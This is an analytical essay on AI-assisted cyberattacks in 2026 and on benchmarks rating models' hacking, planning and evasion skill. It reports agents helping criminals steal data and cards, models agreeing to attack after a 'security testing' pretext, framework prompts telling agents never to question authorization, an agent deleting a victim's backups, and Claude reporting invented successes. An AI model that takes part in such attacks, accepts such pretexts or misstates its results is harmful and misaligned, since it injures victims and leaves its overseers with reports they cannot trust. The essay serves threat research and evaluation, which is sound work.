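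The FBI warned on November 13 that some attackers using ARTEX had gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that most of them connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which rarely refused when users described the work as security testing. Google considers the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI, and ARTEX's users seem to have got around it. The programmer removed the original in October, but copies remain in use. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that Japan's computer emergency center had found about 1,000 servers that attackers were probably using for AI-driven attacks, most of them with tools like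 ARTEX.

None of this contradicts Google's statement, because a person still gives ARTEX its target. Its users also don't always work alone. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organizations, and most of the attacks were carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

### Many victims or one defended target

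The PaperCut campaign suited parallel work because no victim depended on another. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one. Suppose that p is 99 percent, as it might be when an attacker repeats one exploit on hundreds of servers. Then 12 agents are up to 11 times as fast as one, and 200 agents up to 67 times. Inside a single network, the attacker often needs a password from one computer before trying the next. If that reduces p to 50 percent, 12 agents are at most 1.8 times as fast, and 200 agents still don't quite reach two. Both values of p are invented, but extra agents clearly help much less when the steps depend on each other.

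Mass campaigns can also succeed even if many of their attacks fail. The table compares how many organizations attackers targeted, or had already entered, with how many they got further into.

| Operation | Starting point | Further success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI in Thailand | Targets at 45 universities | Data from 3 | 7% |
| PaperCut campaign | 395 organizations already broken into | Full control of the network at 12 | 3% |
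| ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, an IT company | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised | About 7% |
| ARTEX in the hands of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organizations | At least 9 compromised | About 4.5% |

The shares measure different things, so they don't show which attacker was best. (Infosecurity Magazine writes that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to all 2,250 environments, but iAfrica reports that 2,250 were attempted and that the security company Huntress found 162 compromised.) A 3 percent success rate can be enough for an attacker who will take any victim, but one who needed a particular organization among the 395 in the PaperCut campaign would have had about a 3 percent chance of full control. That figure probably understates what the agents could do, because the attacker never followed up on many of the victims.

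Failed attempts also matter less when there are many victims. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* counts 2,165 attempts in the attacker's logs and only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which the attacker could type commands directly. The attacker got into 440 systems, so these sessions must be a narrower kind of success than a break-in. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the attack on at least one target, but the campaign continued elsewhere. Against a single target, one block could have ended the operation, and a hundred rounds of retries would have given its security staff plenty to investigate. The FBI says ARTEX's traffic is also noisy enough to set off alerts, and that ARTEX succeeds partly because defenders have so little time to respond.

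An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is closer to what a long operation requires. The Israeli company Dream told the Financial Times that the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in roughly four days. Finding a way through connected systems is harder to divide up than repeating one exploit. But many of the specialists who commented to SC Media would not call the attack fully autonomous, and four days is short compared with the seven months the SVR spent spying through SolarWinds's software.

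Agents can also do some of the slow preparation for a difficult target. In May 2026, Sophos found about a dozen agents inside a customer's network, writing malware and testing it against three companies' security products, each on its own virtual machine. The agents saved every result in a shared version history and improved on it in the next round, producing nearly 80 modules, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). The operator later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. These agents built on each other's work, which the agents in BOSSAI could not do without their operator.

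The PaperCut attacker's notes would also be useful in a longer operation because they let work resume after an interruption. When investigators copied the files, 45 victims still had working connections back to the attacker. The notes also included problems with tools that security software had blocked, and ideas for getting around them. But Blackpoint Cyber describes no case in which the attacker reacted to a block by leaving the victim alone for a while, as a spy trying to keep access might have done.

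## How AI-assisted attackers exposed themselves in 2026

Blackpoint Cyber could read the PaperCut attacker's notes only because the attacker had left a server open to the internet. BOSSAI's operator also left a server exposed. Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted hacking in 2026 comes from such mistakes. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August study of how attackers use AI, relies on prompt logs and other files the attackers left behind. These files show in unusual detail how people work with agents, but they cover only attackers careless enough to leave them.

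### An agent that shared the wrong folder

Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave orders to an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek to decide what to do. After one of these orders, it started a file server, a program that lets other computers download files. The agent shared the hacker's whole home directory instead of a separate folder, which would have been safe. Anyone on the internet could then read the hacker's access keys, target lists and command history, and the logs of the agent's attacks.

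The agent made the mistake, but the hacker may have contributed to it by asking for a file server without naming a folder. Unit 42 does not quote the order. The hacker was careful in other ways: they deleted attack tools from folders after using them and sent requests to American models through an intermediary.

The hacker and the agent together tried to break into more than 460 targets. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems, all by hand. There may have been more victims, because the hacker deleted one list of targets. The agent has no confirmed break-ins. In the one attack session Unit 42 describes, the agent gave up on one product, chose another with 25,209 installations in China, and checked a sample of about 100. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the agent couldn't get into any of them.

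Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high, since the agent checked the versions of only about 40 systems. If each check took five minutes, a person would need less than four hours, plus perhaps a day or two to choose the product. Even if the estimate is right, the work produced no break-ins, and one badly executed order exposed the hacker's manual work as well.

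### Hacked servers, open panels and stolen cards

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, describes an attacker who exposed himself by running Claude Code and Codex on a server he had broken into. The agents stored their logs there. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's entire working directory and gave it to the researchers, who found more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

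He also asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Later he confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

In three other cases, it is unclear whether a person or an agent exposed the files. The security company Gambit recovered a server on which an attacker kept tools and stolen data. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign against online shops in which the attacker used three open-source programs: Strix to look for weaknesses, Cairn to break in, and Hermes to direct the work. The attacker took more than 600,000 unexpired card numbers from two companies.

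The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost per scan, across 101 completed scans. As @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* points out, it is not the full cost of breaking into a company. Sela puts the AI bill for about seven weeks at $12,000 to $18,000. Divided among the 27 companies the attacker is known to have entered in six days of September, that is $440 to $670 each. This estimate is too high because the attacker also broke into other companies during the seven weeks, but the true figure is probably well above $25.

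In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for Cairn installations that their owners had accidentally left open. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the attacks as they happened. Satter's Reuters article *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reports that one Chinese-speaking hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and had them attack more than 1,200 websites. They broke into more than 100. Fagerland estimated that each successful break-in cost about $50, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*.

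Another attacker used Strix and probably Cairn against payment companies in November. The attacker routed traffic through 3,537 proxies to hide its origin and cleaned up inside victims' systems afterward, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). But the server holding the stolen cards and the agents' logs was open to anyone. The price of $3 per target is again misleading, because it excludes Cairn, which the security company SOCRadar thinks did most of the stealing (TuttoTech, *Rubati i dati di oltre 700.000 carte di pagamento con l'AI*, 2026).

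The table also includes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic called their operational security "mixed" in its September 2026 report.

| Case | Attempted | Confirmed successes | Cost of AI | Error, and who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in Addis Ababa, June | No total published | At least 14 companies | Unknown; he used stolen installations of Claude | Ran agents on a hacked server and gave one his résumé (person) |
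| Hermes Agent hacker, July | More than 460 targets | Data from 3 organizations, commands run on 11 systems | Unknown | Shared the home directory (agent, after an order) |
| Online shops, September | 105 attack projects in six days | At least 27 companies | $12,000–18,000 over seven weeks | Left records on a server that researchers recovered (unclear) |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, September | No total published | Data of about 200 organizations through one software company, among other thefts | Partly charged to victims through stolen access keys | Exposed a server address, access tokens and a proxy password (one operator, according to Anthropic) |
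| Chinese-speaking Cairn user, October | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 | About $5,000 | Left the control panel open (unclear) |
| Payment companies, November | 26 companies scanned | Cards from 3 processors | $75.77 for 24 scans, without Cairn | Left the working directory open (unclear) |

Some of the successes are less certain than others. Sela accepted some of the agents' own claims after checking a substantial part of them, and Claude had reported invented successes to GTG-1002's operators. Some break-ins were also shallow. Deere, the farm equipment maker, confirmed an incident to Reuters but saw no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the home appliance company SharkNinja said its hacked site held only product support material. Counts of shops with card-stealing code range from five companies in Sela's summary to 19 in @IT's account and 119 websites in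 Origo's, perhaps because the counts cover different parts of the campaign.

### Why agents leave more behind

A person hacking alone can keep most of the plan in their head, but an AI agent needs it in writing because it starts each session with only the information its files or its operator provide. According to Sela, Hermes keeps a permanent memory, a searchable archive of past sessions and instructions that it writes and edits for itself. These records help an attacker run a long campaign, but investigators who reach the server get all of them. The logs in the OALABS case included the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the model's reasoning. There were so many that the researchers had Claude write a program to sort them.

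An attacker's stored AI instructions can reveal a lot even without the chats. Talos recovered no chats from one attacker who was collecting passwords and access keys, but it found the standing instructions for the attacker's AI. These described the system's purpose, listed the services it could search and gave counts for some of the keys it had collected. They also noted that the user spoke aloud to the AI in French.

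Attackers can delete such files, as the attacker in the Gambit case did with 57 of the 105 attack projects before researchers could study them. But agents like the PaperCut attacker's need written notes to take up each other's work, so deleting the notes makes it harder for them to coordinate. Conti faced a similar trade-off with its chat servers. An operation that relies more on agents for coordination has to keep more of its plan in files.

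Attackers also reuse the same agent for unrelated tasks. People tend to ask whichever assistant is already open, which may explain why a résumé was among the records of 14 break-ins. The OALABS attacker's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer and still contained the developer's old sessions. The agent had also logged the theft, so the researchers could date it to February 16, 2026.

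Agents also do things that no person reviews. The attacker in the Gambit case typed 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions, only a few for each target. In late August, Strix ran for 633 hours in 195 hours of clock time, an average of about three scans at once, day and night. At one victim, a bicycle retailer, an agent tried to hide the break-in by removing working tables it had created in the database. According to @IT, it matched their names too broadly and deleted 180 tables, including the administrator's own backups. Damage of this kind leads companies to investigate.

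Unit 42 argues that autonomous agents create new security risks for attackers and leave evidence that manual work would not. This is true of the agents' logs but not of everything in the open folder, since a person working without AI would also have had a command history, tools and a list of targets. People were also leaving servers open by accident long before agents existed. A single mistake reveals more when attackers use agents, but it is less clear that agents make mistakes more often than people do.

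### Knowing good practice and following it

The Hermes agent shared a home directory with the whole internet, though a current model would almost certainly advise against this if asked. An agent concentrates on its task, and it is easier to check that a file has been shared than that a secret has been kept. The order probably didn't mention secrecy, and the agent may have had no reason to think about who else could connect.

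The prompts that Sela quotes suggest that the operator had to supply some of the caution. In one, the operator asked whether the card-stealing code stood out on the page. In others, the operator told the agent to clear traces from the target or to delete uploaded and temporary files first. The agent might have taken these precautions anyway. A careful operator might remind even a competent agent, and Sela doesn't report what the agent did without reminders.

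In the November case, an agent noted that a target "looks like it could be a criminal infrastructure", according to iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers*, but it carried on. A human thief might have stopped to consider the risk of robbing other criminals. Strix's built-in instructions, however, tell agents that the work is fully authorized and that they must never question that authority. An attacker who stops a model from objecting in this way may also lose its warnings about risky targets.

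The cover story that attackers use to get models to cooperate may have a similar effect. The OALABS attacker said he was doing authorized security testing, and for each target he breached, Claude drafted a document headed "PENTEST-REPORT" that explained how he had got in. A legitimate tester needs such reports for clients, but for an attacker they are evidence of a crime. If a model treats the work as authorized, there is good reason to keep thorough records and little reason to protect the person giving the orders.

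GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware whenever a security product caught it, which shows that agents can handle operational security when assigned to it. The failures in 2026 mostly involved things nobody had asked the agents to protect. But nobody in these cases ran the same agent with and without instructions to stay hidden, so the cases can't show how much a better prompt would have helped.

Access to AI didn't make attackers careful either. Talos describes a bulk-mail operator who let AI build almost the whole system, rarely reviewed the code and accepted weak passwords and poorly secured services. It also found exposed passwords and weak separation between projects in the files of someone running a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. This probably applies to secrecy as well, because someone who doesn't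 know a precaution is needed won't notice that the agent has left it out.

### What the visible cases cannot show

Researchers could study most of these cases because someone had been careless, so the cases don't show that AI-assisted attackers are usually careless. Fagerland looked only for open Cairn installations, so every installation he found was open. To calculate how often Cairn users leave their installations open, he would also need to know how many attackers use it behind a password, and nobody has published that number.

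The known cases can give a misleading picture of attackers who use agents. Suppose 1,000 attackers use agents and 100 of them are careless. If researchers find half of the careless attackers and 1 percent of the careful ones, they will find 50 careless attackers and 9 careful ones. About 85 percent of the attackers they find will be careless, compared with 10 percent of all 1,000.

| | Careful | Careless | All |
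|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being found | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Attackers found | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Share of those found | 15% | 85% | 100% |
| Break-ins per attacker | 20 | 5 | 18.5 |

Careless attackers make up 10 percent of the total but 85 percent of those found. The researchers would also underestimate what attackers achieve, because the 59 they found broke into an average of 7.3 organizations each, compared with 18.5 for all 1,000. They also couldn't work out an attacker's chance of being found from the number of cases alone. If there were only 118 attackers, all careless, researchers would again find 59, but the chance of being found would be 50 percent instead of 5.9 percent.

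The number of break-ins could also be biased upward, because an attacker with hundreds of victims gives more people a chance to notice, and companies prefer to write about large thefts. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical cases. It found the ShinyHunters affiliates through their use of Claude, so its sample doesn't depend on someone finding an open server. But like the study of 832 banned accounts, the sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught.

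These attackers are also hard to compare with hackers who don't use AI, because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI unless they have the logs, as ReversingLabs found with GTG-20006's malware. Investigators may therefore count a careful attacker who uses agents as one who doesn't use AI. This would make AI users look more careless than other hackers even if both groups were equally careful.

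Two of the cases may also involve the same attacker. Like the attacker in the Gambit case, the hacker whom Fagerland watched gave instructions in Chinese, used Cairn and attacked online shops. That hacker started three days after Gambit published its findings. The overlap and timing may be coincidental, since Cairn is popular. Satter mentions both campaigns without linking them. If one person was behind both, a list of cases would count the same bad habits twice.

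Researchers have drawn different lessons from the attacks they see. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* quotes Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, as saying that most of the AI attacks his team was seeing were "not very successful". Fagerland, who had assumed that agents would need at least some supervision, decided three months later that this was no longer true. Agents may have improved in the meantime, but the two men were also looking at different attackers.

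The cases are still good evidence that an agent can expose its own operator, and that attackers who work hard to hide their traffic can leave the results of the attack in the open. Investigations that begin with a victim's network would also reveal attackers who kept their own files safe, but would still miss those no victim noticed.

### How much exposure cost the attackers

Many of these attackers got what they wanted before anyone exposed them, or while researchers were watching. The attack on the shops was still running when Sela described it in September. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. If carelessness doesn't stop an attacker from stealing, operational security may matter less than the earlier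 state operations suggest.

This argument works well for extortion, because a group that threatens to publish stolen files has to tell the victim about the theft anyway. The affiliates even put one victim's data on a public website to increase the pressure. They needed to stay hidden only until they had copied the data, which in one case took hours. After that, they mainly had to protect their identities and the servers they wanted to keep using.

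Stolen cards are worth money only until the banks cancel them. The attacker in the November case took 737,793 card numbers, of which 400,250 had not expired. SOCRadar published its findings five days after the last recorded activity and offered to help card issuers identify the affected cards. SOCRadar had not seen the data for sale. If the banks replace the cards quickly, the attacker could have one of the largest hauls of the year and earn little from it. Counting the stolen cards, or the labor-hours that went into stealing them, would then overstate the attacker's success.

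The hacker may also have made less money from the break-ins Fagerland watched than you would expect from their number. TechRadar reports that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems to steal money later. Fagerland and Reuters were warning victims by mid-October, three weeks after the campaign began. Nobody knows how much the hacker had taken by then. But starting again would be cheap, since the whole campaign cost about $5,000 in AI use. An attacker who will accept any victim has less reason to protect access to old ones when agents can find a hundred new ones in three weeks.

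An attacker who has been identified can't fix that so easily with money. The GRU's officers kept their jobs after governments named them because the Russian state protected them. There is no sign that a state protects the young man in Addis Ababa, and OALABS obtained both his résumé and the records of his break-ins from the same set of logs. Unit 42 places the Hermes Agent hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China. The agent spent part of its time attacking Chinese systems indiscriminately, which is dangerous for someone who lives in China.

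## Tests that score planning and operational security

Nobody knows how many careful attackers used AI in 2026 without being noticed. But testers can see every attempt a model makes, including the failures, and can run the same attack many times. Until recently, they mostly scored whether a model could find a flaw or break into a system, and paid much less attention to how well it planned an operation or kept it hidden.

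### Earlier tests of separate skills

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a list of hacking skills that the AI security company first published in 2024, already included operational security. It covered getting past security software, adapting to what a particular target monitors, and limiting what investigators can learn after discovering an operation. One sample question was whether a model can run an operation so that the discovery of one tool doesn't give away the rest, as the SolarWinds attackers tried to do.

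Irregular left planning off the list because it considered planning a general skill, even though it had found that weak planning often held AI systems back. Leaving it off is reasonable for a list of hacking skills, but a model could do well on every item and still be unable to carry out an operation.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a benchmark of 50 challenges that included operational security. Its reported scores are mainly of historical interest because they are for Gemini 2.0, which is now far behind the best models. Because the challenges are separate, they also can't show whether a model would keep an entire operation hidden.

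### How SOLVE+ rates an operation

Irregular changed its mind about planning in 2026. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for rating the difficulty of a whole attack scenario. Test designers rate the scenario once, before any model attempts it. If a model completes it, the rating indicates how much skill that took.

SOLVE+ covers six capabilities. Two, finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, come from SOLVE, an older system that leading AI labs had used for 18 months. The four new ones are gathering intelligence, deceiving people, operational security and planning. Irregular calls the last "planning, orchestration and operational diversity", and it includes coordinating the steps and using a range of tools.

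Irregular scores each capability, normally from 0 to 10, by how difficult the work would be for a person. A newcomer to security research could handle anything below 4, while 9 and above requires top skills. Written guidelines describe what each number means. For the amount of searching an attacker must do, a 1 means scanning a known address once, and a 9 means searching a vast target that actively hides information about itself. Irregular admits that the scale is subjective and has colleagues review the scores before it uses a new test.

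The method leaves out ordinary programming, which other tests cover. It also leaves out physical actions, such as the courier carrying Stuxnet into Natanz or the GRU team using a rental car in The Hague.

To rate a scenario, the designers divide it into steps and score each step on every capability except planning. They combine those scores with the formula

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

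where each c is the score for one capability and n is the number of capabilities, normally five. The subtraction cancels out any capability with a score of 0, since e^0 is 1. In Irregular's example, a step has a score of 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for operational security. The calculation is ln(20.1 + 6.7 − 1), which gives 3.2. If both scores were 3.0, the step would get 3.7.

The hardest capability largely determines the score, so operational security adds little when it is the easier part of the step. But a step with 3.0 for the exploit and 8.0 for operational security would get 8.0.

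A similar formula combines the steps into a score for the scenario, with planning added once at the end:

SOLVE+ = orch/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Each s is the score of one step, n is the number of steps, and orch is the planning score for the whole operation.

### An example based on APT29

Irregular tried the method on a ten-step scenario that MITRE built from public reports about APT29, the SVR group behind the SolarWinds operation. The scenario draws on several of the group's other campaigns. In it, the attackers first send malware to many people and quickly take whatever they can reach. If a victim seems valuable, they switch to a quieter tool, remove the first one, steal passwords and move to a second computer.

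The scenario's planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84 (4.2/5) to its total of 5.4, and the ten steps account for the other 4.56. The hardest step was moving to the second computer, at 3.4, followed by collecting and removing data from the first, at 3.0. Operational security made almost no difference to either score. Collecting data from the second computer scored only 0.8, but most of that came from operational security. For the total to be 5.4, the other seven steps must average about 2.

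Every step is therefore easy by Irregular's standards, but the operation as a whole is of medium difficulty, meaning an experienced researcher could do it. The number of steps accounts for more of this difference than planning does. The formula raises the score from 3.4 for the hardest step to 4.56 for all ten.

Neither formula has a term for time, so a group that stayed inside its victims' networks for months can still get only a medium rating. Having to stay hidden for seven months instead of a day would raise the score only if the designers allowed for this when they rated planning or operational security.

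### Whether planning adds at most two points

Because the formula divides the planning score by five, planning can add at most two points. Irregular describes this limit as its current best estimate, based on its own data. In the APT29 scenario, even a planning score of 10 would raise the total only to 6.6, which is still rated medium.

The scale is logarithmic, so if a point means the same thing everywhere on it, each point multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, and two points multiply it by about 7.4. The two-point limit therefore implies that planning never makes an operation more than about seven times as hard as its steps.

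Irregular also considered treating planning like the other capabilities when combining scores. The table shows the results of both methods for the APT29 scenario, using its actual planning score and two invented ones.

| Planning score | Total with planning divided by five | Total with planning combined like the other capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4.2 (actual) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

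The method Irregular chose gives planning more weight in its own example, but much less in an operation where planning is the hardest part. An operation with simple steps that are extremely hard to fit together could never score high because of its planning. This limit seems reasonable for scenarios that fit inside a test network. It is harder to accept for an operation like Stuxnet, where several agencies in at least two countries had to work together, although much of that work would fall outside SOLVE+ anyway.

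Neither method allows for the possibility that one lapse in secrecy ends the operation. Suppose that each step, like each victim in the SolarWinds example, has a small, independent chance of revealing the whole operation. The table uses invented chances to compare the SOLVE+ score with the probability of finishing without a lapse, for operations in which every step is rated 3.0.

| Number of steps | SOLVE+ score before planning | Chance of no lapse at 1% per step | Chance of no lapse at 0.1% per step |
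|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 7.6 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.004% | 37% |

SOLVE+ gives longer operations higher scores, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in steps, but it can't show how much a small improvement in carefulness matters. Over 100 steps, reducing the risk of detection at each step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the chance of staying hidden from 37 to 90 percent. The extra care might hardly change the SOLVE+ score, since adding a 1.9 for operational security to a 3.0 for the exploit raises a step's score by only 0.2.

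Unlike the lapse model, SOLVE+ rates how skilled an attacker has to be, but an intelligence service also needs to know how often a skilled attacker will slip up. The lapse model is too strict for most real operations. For example, the SolarWinds operation continued after the Justice Department discovered suspicious traffic, and the GRU kept publishing the Democrats' emails after the break-in was public knowledge.

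Testers who report a single level for each model have a related problem. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends plotting a model's success rate against difficulty and setting its level at the difficulty where the rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10 percent. A threshold that low makes sense for writing exploits, because an attacker can often try ten times and use the one that works. But an agent that stayed hidden 10 percent of the time would be of little use to a spy agency, so the threshold for operational security would need to be much higher, perhaps 90 or 99 percent.

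### Better at long attacks, no better at evasion

Irregular devised SOLVE+ for its own collection of multi-step tests, which *CyScenarioBench* describes. The company studies real attacks, works out what decisions the attackers faced, and builds new networks that pose similar problems. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have learned the answers in training. The hardest are full campaigns with several possible routes, in which a model has to recover from its own mistakes.

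CyScenarioBench comes closer than most alternatives to testing operational security. Its networks contain simulated employees, some easier to trick than others, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. Irregular doesn't report how often these tools caught a model or whether that ended the attempt, so a model that succeeded may still have been detected. Irregular also acknowledges that the benchmark measures only roughly how errors build up over long attacks, and that it doesn't fully cover several agents working together.

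The scores have risen quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 59 percent of its attempts on average, compared with 27 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

Better hacking would also have raised the scores, so the increase may not be due to better planning alone. On Irregular's short tests of finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol had an 85 percent success rate. A model that succeeds at 85 percent of tasks would get through eight in a row about 27 percent of the time, which happens to be GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the long scenarios. Its score could therefore be this low even if its planning was perfect. GPT-6 Astra got 100 percent on the short tests but still failed 41 percent of the long attempts. Something other than the skills in the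 short tests must have held it back, such as weak planning, harder individual steps or the monitoring tools.

Irregular also tested evasion separately, and the two models scored almost the same, with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Evasion was one of three areas in a set of 22 short challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Since it succeeded every time in the other two areas, both challenges it never solved must have been about evasion.

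This is the best available evidence that operational security doesn't automatically improve with hacking skill, but it comes from only two models by one company and a small number of evasion challenges. The 52 percent average is also hard to interpret without knowing exactly how many challenges there were. If there were five, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 87 percent of the time on the three it could solve; if there were ten, it succeeded about 65 percent of the time on the eight it could solve. An attacker would much prefer the first case, because they would know which defenses the model can reliably get past.

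Even a perfect score would cover only part of what a long operation requires. A model that gets past a security product can still be detected a month later because it comes back too often or steals something the victim is sure to notice is gone.

### Cyber ranges without defenders

Even AISI's hardest individual challenges test skills in isolation, so it built The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

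A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also finished three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. The first version had failed at Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial part.

Doubling the success rate on a long chain may require only a small improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of them to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4 percent to finish six in ten. But at 96.3 percent per step, the first version would have completed 18 steps on average, and it actually completed 22, so the later steps were probably harder for it.

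The Last Ones tests whether a model can keep track of a long attack. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that tries every route as noisily as possible can do as well as a careful one.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, tests planning better than the earlier ranges because it has no planted route to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

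The successful models formed hypotheses about what they saw, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security. The behavior is strong evidence that a model can plan an attack lasting many hours without human help, and not just supply isolated hacking skills.

The models had some advantages. An error in the setup gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so they skipped much of the work of breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well with the simulation. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network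 and one inside.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts also don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A 22 percent failure rate would matter mainly to an attacker who gets only one chance.

Zero Energy also had no security team, and Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" one. A fast model may be able to outpace it. A ransomware gang that starts on a Friday evening and takes over the network in five hours may finish before the company responds. A spy, however, still has to avoid notice after taking over the network.

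Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary users of Astra would not get the same help. Haigh expects downloadable models with similar abilities in 2027, and AI companies could not monitor how attackers use them.

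### RAND's comparison of people and agents

Irregular suggests that a SOLVE+ score can also be used to estimate uplift. If a model completes a step rated at expert level, anyone using the model has expert-level ability for that step. RAND measured uplift more directly, by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three chains of hacking tasks, each forming a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without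 AI.

The differences were mostly not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI didn't help. Suppose half the participants were novices, so about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. If around half of them finished the easiest chain, a difference would have to reach about 22 percentage points to be significant. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of 18 points.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but didn't make them much better at the later questions. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, although these differences were not significant either. Refusals also slowed people down. A model refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of that group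 needed at least three follow-up messages.

Much of this was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had been given eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts without any real hacking knowledge and otherwise did little more than deal with stuck processes.

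Between the experiments, the models improved and went from advising a person in a chat to working as agents. RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. But the switch to agents probably matters a lot for coordination, because a participant with a chatbot still had to decide what to do next, while an agent decides for itself.

The comparison also shows a limit of labor-hour equivalents, which depend on knowing how long a person takes. When almost nobody finishes a challenge in eight hours, these participants can't show how long it takes. An expert could give an estimate, but it would describe the expert's labor, not the novice's ability to do something they couldn't do before.

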